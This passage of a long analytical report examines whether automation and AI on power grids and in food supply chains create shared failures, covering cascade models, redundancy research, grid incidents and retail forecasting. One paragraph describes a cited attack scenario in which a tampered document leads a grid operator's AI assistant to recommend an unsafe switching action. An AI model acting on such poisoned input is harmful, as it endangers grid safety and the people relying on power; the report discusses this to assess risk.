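FLISR is mostly fixed automation. Learned models could add to its benefits by preventing outages as well as shortening them. A better demand forecast gives operators time to start enough generators, and a model that detects an overheating transformer gives a crew time to replace it. Preventing failures of the main system also reduces how often anyone needs the backup.

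The equipment also has weaknesses. The utilities found that the communication network has to be more resilient than the power network, because it has to operate switches when the power network is damaged. One of them, NSTAR, found gaps in its radio coverage. Batteries failed often, and the devices needed more frequent software updates than older equipment. Pepco Holdings was moving to updates by radio, which save technician visits but could also spread a faulty update to many switches at once.

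### Two networks that need each other

Modern power grids rely on communication networks for control, and those networks need electricity. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, cites Italy's 2003 blackout as a case where failures in each network made the other's worse. Network modelers have disagreed about whether such links make blackouts more likely.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which *Nature* published in 2010, modeled the simplest version. There are two networks of equal size, with random links inside each. Every power node depends on one communication node, and that communication node depends on it in return. A cascade then runs as follows:

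1. A random share of the power nodes fails, and their communication partners fail with them.
2. The remaining power network breaks into clusters. Only the largest cluster keeps working, and every node outside it fails along with its partner.
3. These losses break up the communication network, where again only the largest cluster survives. The nodes outside it take their power partners down with them.
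4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until nothing more breaks.

Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, *a* the average number of links per node, and *P* the share still working at the end. For a single network, the result is:

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*aP*))

For two mutually dependent networks with the same *a*, the equations that Buldyrev and colleagues derived reduce to:

*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*aP*))²

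The square appears because a node now has to belong to the largest cluster in both networks. It also makes the collapse abrupt. When *P* is small, the right-hand side of the first equation shrinks in proportion to *P*, so the working part of a single network can shrink gradually to nothing. In the second equation it shrinks with the square of *P*, so a small working part can't sustain itself, and the system either keeps a large working part or loses everything.

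With four links per node, a single network keeps a working core until 75% of its nodes have failed. In the coupled version, if 35% of the nodes fail at first, 46% still work once the failures stop spreading. If just under 39% fail at first, 31% still work, but if slightly more fail, none do. After the same 39% loss, a single network would still have 54% of its nodes working.

A single network with a few highly connected hubs withstands random failures well. In the coupled model, where networks depend on each other, hubs are a weakness because a hub can depend on a poorly connected partner that easily drops out.

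### Adding power flows and a control center

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, object that this model leaves out the purpose of the communication network. The model also misrepresents how blackouts spread. In a real grid, power shifts to other lines when one fails, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away.

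They started with a model of the Polish grid that had 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines. To build the communication network, they copied the grid's layout and rewired 10% of its links at random. They then varied the share of grid nodes with a communication link from zero to 100%, and disabled 5% of the nodes at random.

After the initial damage, the simulation recalculates the flow on every line and disconnects lines that stay overloaded, which shifts more power onto others. Once a minute, a control center collects readings from every node it can reach. It calculates the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloads, and sends commands to the nodes within reach. The cascade ends when no line is overloaded. Korkali and colleagues ran 1,000 random disturbances for each estimate and counted how often the grid still served at least half of its original demand.

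They tested three versions of the link between the networks, and compared them with their own implementation of the Buldyrev model.

| Model | When a node loses power, its communication node | When a node loses communication, its power equipment | Effect of more links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buldyrev type | Fails | Fails | Less robust |
| Ideal smart grid | Runs on batteries | Runs without remote control | More robust |
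| Non-ideal smart grid | Fails with a probability equal to the share of local demand cut off | Runs without remote control | More robust |
| Vulnerable smart grid | Fails with the same probability | Stops at once | Less robust |

The grid was safest when every node was linked, in both the ideal and non-ideal versions. The non-ideal version also did better than an unlinked grid on four other network layouts. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, the 2017 journal version, reaches the same conclusion and finds harm only in the extreme case where a communication failure immediately causes a grid failure. Even in that case, the 2014 version found that more links only slightly reduced the average demand served.

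### Which assumptions reverse the result

In the Buldyrev model, a link between the networks can only spread failure, so removing it always helps. In the Korkali model, the link also carries the readings and commands that stop a cascade. A group of power nodes cut off from the rest fails automatically in the Buldyrev model, but in the Korkali model it can balance its own supply and demand and keep running.

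The vulnerable smart grid has the same control center and power flows as the non-ideal one, but its equipment stops when it loses communication. This difference alone is enough to make links harmful. Operators therefore need to know whether a breaker or pump keeps running safely when its connection drops. Some of the AI devices that CISA and its partners described need an internet connection to function, which makes them more like the vulnerable grid.

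Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, found that adding a few links between two grids reduced the chance of a large cascade in one of them by 70%, because the neighbor could absorb extra load. Beyond a certain point, more links raised the chance again, partly because cascades in the neighbor could spread across. Korkali and colleagues found no intermediate number of links that minimized the risk, but their links carried control signals rather than electricity.

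The Korkali result is good evidence that automation can dampen cascading failures. It is much weaker evidence about common-mode failures, because the simulated control center never makes a mistake. It has accurate readings and a correct model of the grid, and nobody attacks it. A learned model that misjudges an ice storm could send a harmful command to every node within reach, and more links would then mean more damage. Korkali and colleagues acknowledge that automation can let a cyberattack reach more components. They also warn that their simplified power equations become particularly inaccurate for very large cascades, which matter most for a catastrophe fallback.

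*SoK* describes how AI might amplify cascades. In one scenario, an attacker alters a document that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, a hurried operator accepts it, and other software reuses the same false information, which slows the recovery. A map of cables and pipes would not show how failures spread through shared models. The survey organizes such mechanisms but doesn't measure how often they occur, so it can't show whether AI amplifies more cascades than it stops. The answer probably differs between uses, because a model that only sheds load within fixed limits resembles Korkali's control center much more than an assistant that can recommend anything does.

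### When added safeguards cause failures

*Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1984) gives a more general reason to doubt that additional safeguards always help. Parts of a complex system interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and trouble in a tightly coupled system spreads before people have time to understand it. Perrow argues that systems with both properties will occasionally have serious accidents whatever their operators do, and that precautions can create new kinds of accident by adding complexity. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow's argument applies only partly to FLISR, which loosens the coupling by giving customers a second route for power but also removes the few minutes in which an operator could notice a wrong command.

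*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) uses an invented aircraft to show how a spare part can make a system more dangerous. The aircraft can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four, because the extra engines increase the risk of an explosion by more than they reduce the risk of losing all power. Boeing has used the same reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines.

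A backup also needs something to detect the failure and switch over, and Downer points out that this mechanism is often a single point of failure. Switching may achieve nothing if the backup is a copy of the system that failed. In 1996, a guidance computer on the Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software couldn't handle a number that was too large. An identical backup computer shut down within milliseconds of it for the same reason.

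Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applied this reasoning to people. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could backfire in three ways:

- **Shared faults.** Each new guard might be working for the attackers, and one insider can defeat the whole force.
- **Diffused responsibility.** Each guard may make less effort, expecting the others to make up for it.
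- **Risk-taking.** Managers who feel safer may accept more danger elsewhere.

The last two also apply to staff who work alongside software. An operator may stop checking a forecast because a second model has already checked it. A utility may run its lines closer to their limits because it trusts the controls to react in time. Downer gives the example of NASA, which knew that the O-ring seals on the Space Shuttle's boosters were a problem but kept flying, partly because each ring had a second one behind it. Both rings failed on *Challenger* in 1986.

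Critics accept that these effects exist but question their size. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replaced the subtraction with a 15% proportional reduction for each added guard. The force then peaks at about 92% with five guards and never falls to zero. With a 5% reduction, it approaches 100%. Bunn adds that guards may fight harder when they have a realistic chance of winning, and that a larger force can require two people for every critical task, which hinders an insider. No public data showed which assumption was right, so Bunn proposed measuring the effect in mock attacks.

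*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a guard force and found support for two of Sagan's mechanisms. Insiders could make additional guards counterproductive, and diffused responsibility made this worse. Risk-taking alone did not make added guards counterproductive, but it left the system more exposed to insiders. An earlier version held supervisory capacity constant while the number of guards grew, so part of the result follows from that assumption. A utility that adds automated controls without adding engineers to test them would be in a similar position.

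A broader reply to Perrow and Sagan is that operators can manage the side effects of redundancy, at least when they have long experience with the equipment and learn from frequent small failures. Researchers who study organizations with unusually good safety records, such as aircraft carriers, regard redundancy as one of the main reasons for those records. Aircraft also depend on redundancy throughout and are very safe.

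### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows how large the rare failure has to be to cancel the everyday gain. Suppose automation cuts the average customer's yearly time without power from 2 hours to 1.2, a saving of 0.8 hours. Suppose it also makes a common failure more likely, one that disables the grid and its backups for 30 days, or 720 hours. If every hour without power does equal harm, the gain disappears when automation raises the yearly probability of that failure by:

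0.8 / 720 ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11 percentage points

This corresponds to one additional 30-day failure every 900 years. Automation leaves customers better off on average only if it adds fewer failures than that.

The saving of 0.8 hours (48 minutes) is a high estimate for most customers. FLISR saved 39 minutes for each customer in the path of a fault, and most customers are not in the path of one every year. The 18 million minutes saved come to about one minute for each of the five utilities' roughly 16 million customers. Automation covered only part of their networks, so wider use would save more. The threshold rises and falls with the saving, so if automation saved only 0.1 hours a year, an increase of 0.014 percentage points would cancel the gain.

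Counting every hour equally also makes automation look better than it should, because an hour in a long outage does more harm than an hour in a short one. In a two-hour outage, food stays cold and phone batteries last. Over a month, fuel, medicine and clean water run out, and repair crews face the same shortages as everyone else. One way to represent this is to make harm proportional to duration raised to a power *k*. For simplicity, suppose an ordinary outage happens once a year and lasts 2 hours without automation or 1.2 hours with it.

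| How harm grows with duration | Increase in yearly probability that cancels the gain | One additional 30-day failure every |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion (*k* = 1) | 0.11 percentage points | 900 years |
| Faster (*k* = 1.5) | 0.008 percentage points | 13,000 years |
| With the square (*k* = 2) | 0.0005 percentage points | 200,000 years |

Nobody knows the right value of *k*, and it may not be constant. Harm might grow more slowly once people have evacuated or neighboring regions have sent help. Automation might also prevent some of the 30-day failures, in the way Korkali and colleagues describe, so the relevant figure is the net change in these failures. If automation prevents more than it causes, there is no trade-off.

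### Why nobody can measure the threshold

An observer would need about 2,700 years of grid operation without a 30-day failure to show with 95% confidence that the yearly probability of one is below 0.11%. A hundred grids could supply that in 27 years, but only if they were independent and stayed the same. Neither condition is likely to hold. Software updates change the system every few months, and if all hundred grids run the same product, a hidden fault in it could affect them all together, so they would provide little more evidence about that fault than one grid would. Showing that automation had raised the probability would take even longer, because the observer would also need a reliable figure for grids without automation.

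Engineers often estimate a system's reliability by multiplying the failure rates of its separate parts. Downer explains that this lets manufacturers demonstrate levels of reliability that no laboratory could test, but the result holds only if the parts are independent. Before 1982, the aviation industry considered the failure of all four engines on an airliner so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. That year, a British Airways 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The crew restarted them after gliding out of the cloud.

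Aircraft are generally as safe as regulators predict. Downer attributes this mainly to decades of records from earlier aircraft, which new designs closely resemble, and only slightly to the safety calculations. A utility that replaces its forecasting model every year has no comparable record.

The calculation assumes that the backups fail whenever the automated grid does. If an independent fallback could maintain essential services in nine out of ten such failures, the expected loss would drop from 720 hours to 72, and the threshold would rise from 0.11 to 1.1 percentage points. A utility can therefore accept more risk from automating its main system if its fallback does not share that system's software. This makes premise 4 better read as an argument against automating both systems than as an argument against automation in general.

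## Electricity grids

Electricity grids offer the best evidence on whether automated systems and their backups fail together. Utilities have run grids by computer for decades, and large failures usually lead to public investigations. Nearly all the equipment investigated followed fixed rules, because learned models still control little of the grid.

### Forecasts, advice and control

Forecasting is the most established use of AI on the grid. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory (INL), Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) write that learned models now often outperform older statistical methods. They cite a study in which combining learned forecasts with live sensor data cut grid imbalances by up to 30%. Utilities also use AI to forecast outages, as the Californian utility PG&E did in March 2025 to get repair crews ready before a storm.

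Other tools advise control-room operators. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly NREL) has built eGridGPT, which combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the real grid. A related tool, SEA-IT, sorts the alarms that a storm can set off. In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki gives an example in which SEA-IT reports overloaded lines and falling frequency, then prompts the operator to answer yes or no to rerunning a calculation or changing the output of generators.

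*GridMind*, a similar assistant from Argonne National Laboratory, uses language models to choose and coordinate the analyses and established engineering software to produce the numbers. Argonne's researchers tested it on standard grid models with several language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and got consistently correct results. eGridGPT, SEA-IT and GridMind are all research prototypes. California's grid operator has gone further by piloting a commercial assistant, OATI Genie, that reads outage reports and summarizes their likely effect on the grid.

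Requiring a person to approve each step may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Kroposki's figure for a flood of alarms is 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. An operator who receives approval requests at close to that rate can't judge each one independently before answering.

Direct control by learned models is rarer. Stewart and colleagues write that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous control, and that high-consequence actions may need a manual fallback. Their main example of a working system is at Entergy Louisiana, where a model uses smart-meter data to find transformers close to failure, and the system can reroute power or send out crews. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages and saved 48,000 outage minutes. In fault detection, INL's *SI-Assisted Fault Detection* (February 2026) rates the technology at 7 on a nine-point readiness scale and predicts that it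 will be mostly a passive observer for the first few years. The older protection equipment still responds to severe faults independently, so an error in the model does not disable it.

The US Energy Department is funding more ambitious tools through its Genesis Mission, a program to speed up research with AI. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the tools are for grid operations, studies of new connections and real-time support of operators. According to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026), one of the grants is for a scenario-planning tool, which would not control anything.

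Kroposki names full automation of eGridGPT and its digital twin as the next step, and wants control rooms to automate more, "especially in emergency condition". Operators most need help in emergencies, but *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), a presentation from the same laboratory, lists extreme cases the AI was not trained on among the obstacles to using it in grid operation.

### New York's inquiry

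No regulator has published a full list of where utilities use AI, and New York State is now trying to compile one. On September 17, 2026, its Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to describe every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their AI policies. Utilities will have to report twice a year (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026).

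*New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) calls the state's action an audit, but the order only opened an inquiry. The regulators were therefore concerned about growing dependency before they examined the utilities' records. The article, which also appears in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, describes some current uses of AI, none of which involves direct control of the grid. New York utilities model outages and electricity use, Consolidated Edison looks for equipment problems before they affect customers, and the New York Power Authority analyzes drone images of vegetation near its lines.

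In its order, the commission warns of risks including hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". Most of these are faults that a single system can have on its own. Two utilities could each file a reassuring report without revealing that they use the same product. To find shared weaknesses, the commission would also need to know who supplied each model, which version it is, where it runs and whether the backup uses it too.

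*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct from their records what an AI system had read, what it did and why.

### What separate equipment can share

A backup control room usually copies the main one because staff have to take over quickly and need familiar screens, so the two can run the same software even if they are a hundred miles apart. Kroposki's plans for future control rooms include a backup center that is working within hours and a third, virtual one for when staff can't reach either building. Either backup would help after a fire or a flood, but not after a software fault unless it ran different software.

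Devices in the field share firmware, the software built into them. A platform from the meter company Itron supports more than 13 million devices, and Stewart and colleagues report that the company is adding chips that can run AI models in the meter. Running the model locally protects a meter from a lost connection, but not from a faulty model that the company has sent to every meter.

Protection settings are often the same on purpose. Grid rules set the voltage or frequency at which generators are allowed to disconnect, and manufacturers ship thousands of devices with those values. Uniform rules make the grid easier to plan, but they also make many devices respond to a disturbance at the same instant.

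Many solar inverters, which convert a panel's direct current to alternating current, also connect to their manufacturer's cloud service for monitoring and updates. A 2025 study by the consultancy DNV for the industry association SolarPower Europe estimated that losing control of 3,000 MW of capacity could have serious effects on Europe's grid, and that more than a dozen manufacturers could each remotely access well over that amount. In North America, security standards keep cloud services out of the control rooms of large grid operators, which is one reason SEA-IT runs on site. Many smaller utilities face lighter regulation, and Stewart and colleagues report that these utilities have moved to the cloud quickly.

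Time signals are easier to overlook. Some grid sensors compare the timing of the electrical wave at distant points, and they usually get the time from GPS satellites. In January 2016, an error caused some GPS satellites to broadcast a time that was off by about 13 microseconds. On a 60 Hz grid, this shifts a measured angle by 0.000013 × 60 × 360, or about 0.3 degrees, roughly half of what the usual accuracy standard allows. A larger error could have caused automatic controls that relied on those angles to respond incorrectly.

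Learned models add shared data to this list. A utility may have records of only a dozen transformer failures, too few to train a model from scratch, so it may adapt a model someone else trained. INL suggests that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards, could help assemble standard training datasets. Stewart and colleagues also recommend that each utility put its data in one checked store that all its models use. Both ideas would probably make individual models more accurate, but they would also spread any gap or error in the data to every model that learned from it, the problem Cohen and colleagues described in general terms.

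### Five cases

The following cases show how shared components have behaved on real grids.

| Event | What the systems shared | Losses | Did backups hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, August 2003 | Alarm software on a main server and its backup | 61,800 MW of demand, about 50 million people | No, the backup server failed 13 minutes after taking over |
| Germany's 50.2 Hz rule, corrected from 2012 | A cut-off frequency that the rules required | None | Never tested |
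| Blue Cut fire, California, August 2016 | A measurement error and a voltage setting in solar inverters | 1,178 MW of solar output | Yes, other generators made up the loss |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Rising voltage, and plants that did not adjust to it | About 30,000 MW of demand, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal | No, automatic disconnection of customers did not stop the collapse |
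| Attack on Polish energy sites, December 2025 | The same type of firewall, reused passwords and default logins | Remote control of more than 30 wind and solar sites, but no electricity | Yes, the sites kept generating |

AI did not control the equipment in any of these cases, and no public investigation has traced a blackout to AI control. This is weak evidence that AI control is safe, because few grids use it and most utilities could not reconstruct what their AI systems had done. The cases also can't show how often shared components cause failures, since each was included because something was shared. They are more useful for showing how a joint failure happens and what stops it.

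### The alarm that moved to its backup

On August 14, 2003, the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stalled at 2:14 p.m. Nobody in the control room noticed, because a lack of alarms can also mean that the grid is running normally. The server running the software failed at 2:41, and a backup took over. According to the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), the program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed at 2:54.

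This was a common-mode failure. The second server was there in case the first machine broke, but both ran the same faulty program. GE Energy, which supplied the software, later traced the stall to a race condition, a bug that appears only when two processes use the same data at an unlucky moment. The company said the product had previously run for more than three million hours, or about 340 years, without triggering the bug. Routine tests of the backup would therefore almost certainly have missed it.

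The blackout was a cascading failure. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, which pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Staff at neighboring organizations phoned FirstEnergy about signs of trouble, but its operators trusted their screens. The regional coordinator had its own monitoring tool, but it was out of service for most of the afternoon because an employee had fixed a data error and forgotten to turn the tool's automatic runs back on. That failure was unrelated to FirstEnergy's software, which shows that even an independent backup can be unavailable when it is needed.

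The Task Force's simulations suggest that cutting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last important line failed, shortly after 4 p.m., could have prevented the wider blackout. This is about 2.4% of the demand eventually lost. The operators had almost two hours after the alarms stalled, and a working controller of the kind Korkali and colleagues simulated could have used that time. The 2003 blackout therefore supports both automation and the worry about it, and it is evidence against giving the backup a copy of the same program.

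### Inverters that disconnect together

German technical rules once required solar inverters on local networks to disconnect immediately if the grid's frequency rose from its normal 50 Hz to above 50.2 Hz. This did no harm while solar panels were scarce. By 2011 there were so many that crossing the threshold on a sunny day could have removed far more power at once than the 3,000 MW loss that the continental European grid keeps reserves for. The frequency had already gone well above 50.2 Hz in part of Europe in November 2006, when a disturbance split the grid into three.

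Every inverter would have worked as designed. A 2012 ordinance required the owners of about 315,000 larger installations to change their settings, and new rules required most new inverters to reduce their output gradually, by 40% per hertz above 50.2 Hz. Suppose inverters are producing 10,000 MW and the frequency rises to 50.3 Hz. Under the old rule all 10,000 MW would disconnect, while under the new one output would fall by 40% × 0.1, or 4%, which is 400 MW.

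German engineers found this problem before it caused a blackout, but Californian grid operators discovered a similar one during a wildfire. On August 16, 2016, smoke and heat from the Blue Cut fire caused short circuits on high-voltage lines. Each short circuit briefly distorted the electrical wave. NERC's 2017 report on the disturbance found that many inverters misread the distortion as a frequency below 57 Hz and immediately disconnected, removing about 700 MW of generation. The true frequency never fell below about 59.87 Hz. Most of the other lost generation came from inverters set to stop producing when the voltage dropped.

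The solar plants' inverters measured frequency in the same faulty way, even though the plants had different owners and sites and would have looked like separate sources of power. The manufacturer of the affected inverters added a delay so that they would no longer react to a distortion lasting a fraction of a second. When another wildfire caused short circuits in October 2017, NERC found no repeat of the frequency error, but about 900 MW of solar output still dropped because of a second coupling factor, the way the inverters responded to voltage.

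Large users of electricity can also disconnect together if their backup systems use the same settings. In July 2024 a faulty line in northern Virginia caused a series of short voltage dips, and data centers using about 1,500 MW switched to their own backup power almost at once. Much of their protective equipment was set to switch after the same small number of dips. The backups worked for the data centers, but grid operators were left with about 1,500 MW more power than they needed. They managed the surplus, although a bigger cluster of data centers would have been harder to balance.

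### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, the voltage on the Spanish grid rose until generators disconnected to prevent damage. Some of them had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power flow that supports voltage and does no useful work. Losing them raised the voltage further, and more generators disconnected. Spain lost more than 2,000 MW of generation within about 20 seconds, and the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed seconds later. Operators restored the Portuguese transmission grid in about 12 hours and the Spanish one in about 16.

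The Spanish government and an expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that several causes acted together. Many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage rose. Some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the grid operator expected. The government also found that some plants disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed them to. The failure was mainly a cascade, but the fixed operating mode was a shared weakness that left the grid with little ability to stop it.

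The automatic defense against a collapse failed because it was designed for a shortage of power and could not correct the high voltage that was causing the shortage. When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls, and relays disconnect groups of customers to restore the balance. The Spanish and Portuguese relays operated, but disconnecting customers also raises the voltage.

The Spanish government found no evidence of a cyberattack, and neither investigation attributes the blackout to AI. More automation would probably have helped, because plants that adjusted their reactive power automatically could have held the voltage down, which nobody could have done by hand in the last 20 seconds. A fixed control rule would have been enough, so the blackout supports using automatic voltage control but provides little evidence about learned models.

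### The attack on Polish wind and solar sites

On December 29, 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites. CERT Polska, the national cybersecurity response team, reported that every affected site had a FortiGate device, which served as its firewall and its entry point for remote access, and that none required a second proof of identity at login. Companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords at several sites. Once inside, the attackers used default logins to reach the controllers and corrupted the firmware on some.

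The grid operators could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the turbines and panels kept producing electricity. In the model by Korkali and colleagues, links between networks did harm only if equipment stopped as soon as it lost communication. CERT Polska judged that even losing the output of all the sites would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time. The outcome might have been different if the attack had affected ten times as many sites, or if the attackers had deliberately disconnected them, as other attackers did to Ukrainian substations in 2015.

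The attackers also tried to erase computers at a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million people, but security software blocked them. CERT Polska suspects that a language model wrote some of the code for a data-erasing program that the attackers used the same day against a manufacturing company, but no AI system ran the equipment at the wind and solar sites. Ordinary security measures, such as different passwords at each site, would have made the attack much harder.

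### What AI control would change

AI control could increase the number of devices that act on one signal. Suppose that one in ten of the 13 million devices on Itron's platform controlled an appliance using 1 kW, and that a faulty model switched off all these appliances at once. Demand would fall by 1,300 MW, slightly more than the solar output lost during the Blue Cut fire. The real devices are spread over many grids, which would reduce the effect on each grid, but small changes in each home can add up to the output of a large power station.

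Grid operators keep enough reserve to cover the largest single loss they consider credible, such as the loss of a large power station. They could plan for the failure of a model version in the same way. If a single version controls 5,000 MW on a grid with 3,000 MW of reserve, it controls too much, however reliable it has been so far. The operator could divide the devices among different models, or install updates on a small share of them at a time. Random delays of a few seconds or minutes would also help where devices don't need to respond immediately, for the same reason that a gradual response helped in Germany.

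AI control would act faster than people can. This would have helped in 2003, when operators had almost two hours to act and did not use them. But, like automatic switching on local lines, AI control would also leave people less time to notice a wrong command. On the Iberian Peninsula, people had no time to respond to the last stage of the collapse, which was over in seconds. The case for fast automatic action is therefore strongest where people cannot respond in time, and weakest for decisions such as restarting a grid, which takes hours.

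A learned controller's behavior is harder to predict than that of a fixed rule. German engineers could find the 50.2 Hz problem by reading the rule and adding up the panels that followed it, but nobody can read a threshold from a neural network. Stewart and colleagues warn that a model may learn the physical relationships between voltage, frequency and power but still sometimes produce outputs that violate them. They also point out that models trained on simulated data can have gaps wherever the simulation left something out, and models from utilities that use the same simulator could share those gaps.

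Controllers that different companies train on different grids might respond at slightly different moments, which would avoid the sudden loss that a uniform setting can cause. This would need testing before anyone relied on it, because the models in earlier experiments often made the same mistakes. Stewart and colleagues describe a safer arrangement in which a neural network proposes an action and a separate calculation based on the physics of the grid checks it. However, a utility that used the same checker for its main control room and its backup would have another shared component.

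### Using AI to find shared weaknesses

AI can also find weaknesses that people have missed. Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that department officials already use it to look for vulnerabilities in the grid and model how critical systems depend on each other. One of GridMind's agents uses weather forecasts to simulate a hurricane, then works out which equipment could fail and how the outages might spread. If two supposedly separate supplies both fail in the simulated storm, a utility can move one of them before a real one.

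This kind of help is useful because there are too many combinations of line failures to test them all. The model of the Polish grid that Korkali and colleagues used has 2,886 lines, which form about 4.2 million pairs. Kroposki gives a rate of 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes for automated studies with eGridGPT. At that rate, testing every pair would take about 87 days, and testing every group of three would take more than 200 years. A model that learns which combinations are likely to be dangerous can put those first, and engineers can check its suggestions with ordinary simulations. Mistakes in this work are also less harmful than mistakes in controlling the grid, because a false warning only wastes some of an engineer's time. A missed weakness is more serious if the utility treats the search as proof that the grid is safe.

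INL's work on fault detection includes Southern California Edison's AWARE system, which combines learned and physical models to detect small irregularities in the electrical wave and predict which equipment is about to fail. Most of these warnings concern a single worn part, so they prevent independent failures. But the same irregularity in many devices of one make could reveal a common defect while most of the devices still worked. AI tools like this can also be attacked or make errors, and University of Arkansas News' *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI* (2026) describes an Energy Department grant for protecting the AI used on the grid.

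This kind of search can only find weaknesses that its data represent. A simulation that treats each solar plant as a separate generator would not have predicted the Blue Cut losses, because the plants were linked by how their inverters measured frequency. Finding such a fault in advance requires a record of each device's firmware, settings and parts. CyTRICS, an Energy Department program led by INL, tests grid equipment for vulnerabilities and catalogs the components inside it. An AI tool could search those records for parts shared by a main system and its backup, but only if the utility also knows which devices it has installed and what software they run.

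## Food logistics

A shop can keep selling what is on its shelves for hours or days after deliveries stop, whereas a power grid has to balance supply and demand every second. Shelf stock is one backup for the delivery system, and competing shops nearby are another. AI planning can weaken both, because better forecasts let shops hold less stock and competing shops may buy their forecasts from the same company.

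### From forecast to shelf

Before a shopper takes home a carton of milk, software has usually been involved at five points:

1. A model forecasts how many cartons the shop will sell each day.
2. A reordering program compares the forecast with the stock in the shop and on its way, and orders the difference.
3. A warehouse management system tells depot staff which cases to pick and which lorry to load.
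4. Routing software plans the lorry's stops.
5. The till looks up the price and requests approval for the card payment.

One supplier, Blue Yonder, sells software for the first four steps, according to the trade magazine The Grocer. The learned model may make only the forecast, but if the order follows automatically, the milk can ship without anyone looking at that forecast.

### What AI planning adds

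Blue Yonder uses machine learning to model demand and set stock levels for more than 3,000 customers, according to ITPro's *Blue Yonder ransomware attack disrupts grocery, retail, and hospitality firms*. Sainsbury's had finished introducing the software for its fresh, frozen and store-cupboard goods by November 2024, and its chief executive said earlier that year that it was already proving a "game-changer". In a transcript from the technology company TCS, a Morrisons manager blamed the supermarket's older patchwork of systems for manual work, duplicated effort and errors. Such statements don't separate the effect of machine learning from that of replacing old software.

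Outages give some idea of what planning software contributes. Morrisons lost Blue Yonder's systems in November 2024 and later told investors that the disruption had affected its stock accuracy, availability, waste and forecasting (Morrisons, 2025). These effects probably overstate the software's benefit, because a company that had never used it would have kept the staff and procedures for working without it.

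### Why better forecasts shrink the buffer

Shops hold safety stock in case they sell more than the forecast before the next delivery. The standard formula is:

safety stock = *z* × σ × √*L*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the daily forecast error, *L* is the lead time in days between order and delivery, and *z* depends on how rarely the shop is willing to run out. A *z* of 1.65 means that the stock should last in about 95% of lead times. With σ at 20 units and a four-day lead time, the buffer is 1.65 × 20 × √4, or 66 units. If a better model halves σ, the buffer falls to 33 units. For a shop that sells 100 units a day, the buffer would then last about 8 hours instead of 16. The shop also holds the goods it expects to sell before the next delivery, so its total stock would last longer.

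The smaller buffer handles ordinary variation as well as the larger one did, while tying up less money and wasting less milk. But the formula leaves out the chance that deliveries stop altogether. Covering a two-week stop would take 1,400 units, which is 35 standard deviations of the four-day forecast error. Using the square root is also valid only if each day's error is independent of the others. If panic buying pushed every day's sales up by a similar amount, the errors would add up without cancelling, and the shop would need 1.65 × 20 × 4, or 132 units.

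A shop could instead keep the 66 units and use the better forecast to run out less often. Halving σ raises the *z* for the same stock to 3.3, which cuts the chance of running out from 5% to about 0.05% per lead time. A large buffer of fresh milk would spoil, so the choice matters more for rice, tinned food and other goods that keep.

A simulation shows why companies tend to choose the smaller stock. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) modeled a chain of four companies with a port between the factory and the importer. When they tuned the chain for normal demand, the importer, wholesaler and retailer each held a safety stock of one day's sales. A three-day port closure then raised the chain's costs by 19%. A second chain, which followed ordering habits estimated from human players, held much more stock, and the closure raised its costs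 by only 2.5%. But it cost more than twice as much as the first chain in normal conditions, and almost twice as much even with the closure, partly because its orders varied so much.

A company that considers only these costs would choose the lean chain. But the simulation sets the cost of supplying one unit a day late at only twice the cost of storing it for a day, which is far too low for a town running out of food.

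### When competing shops share a supplier

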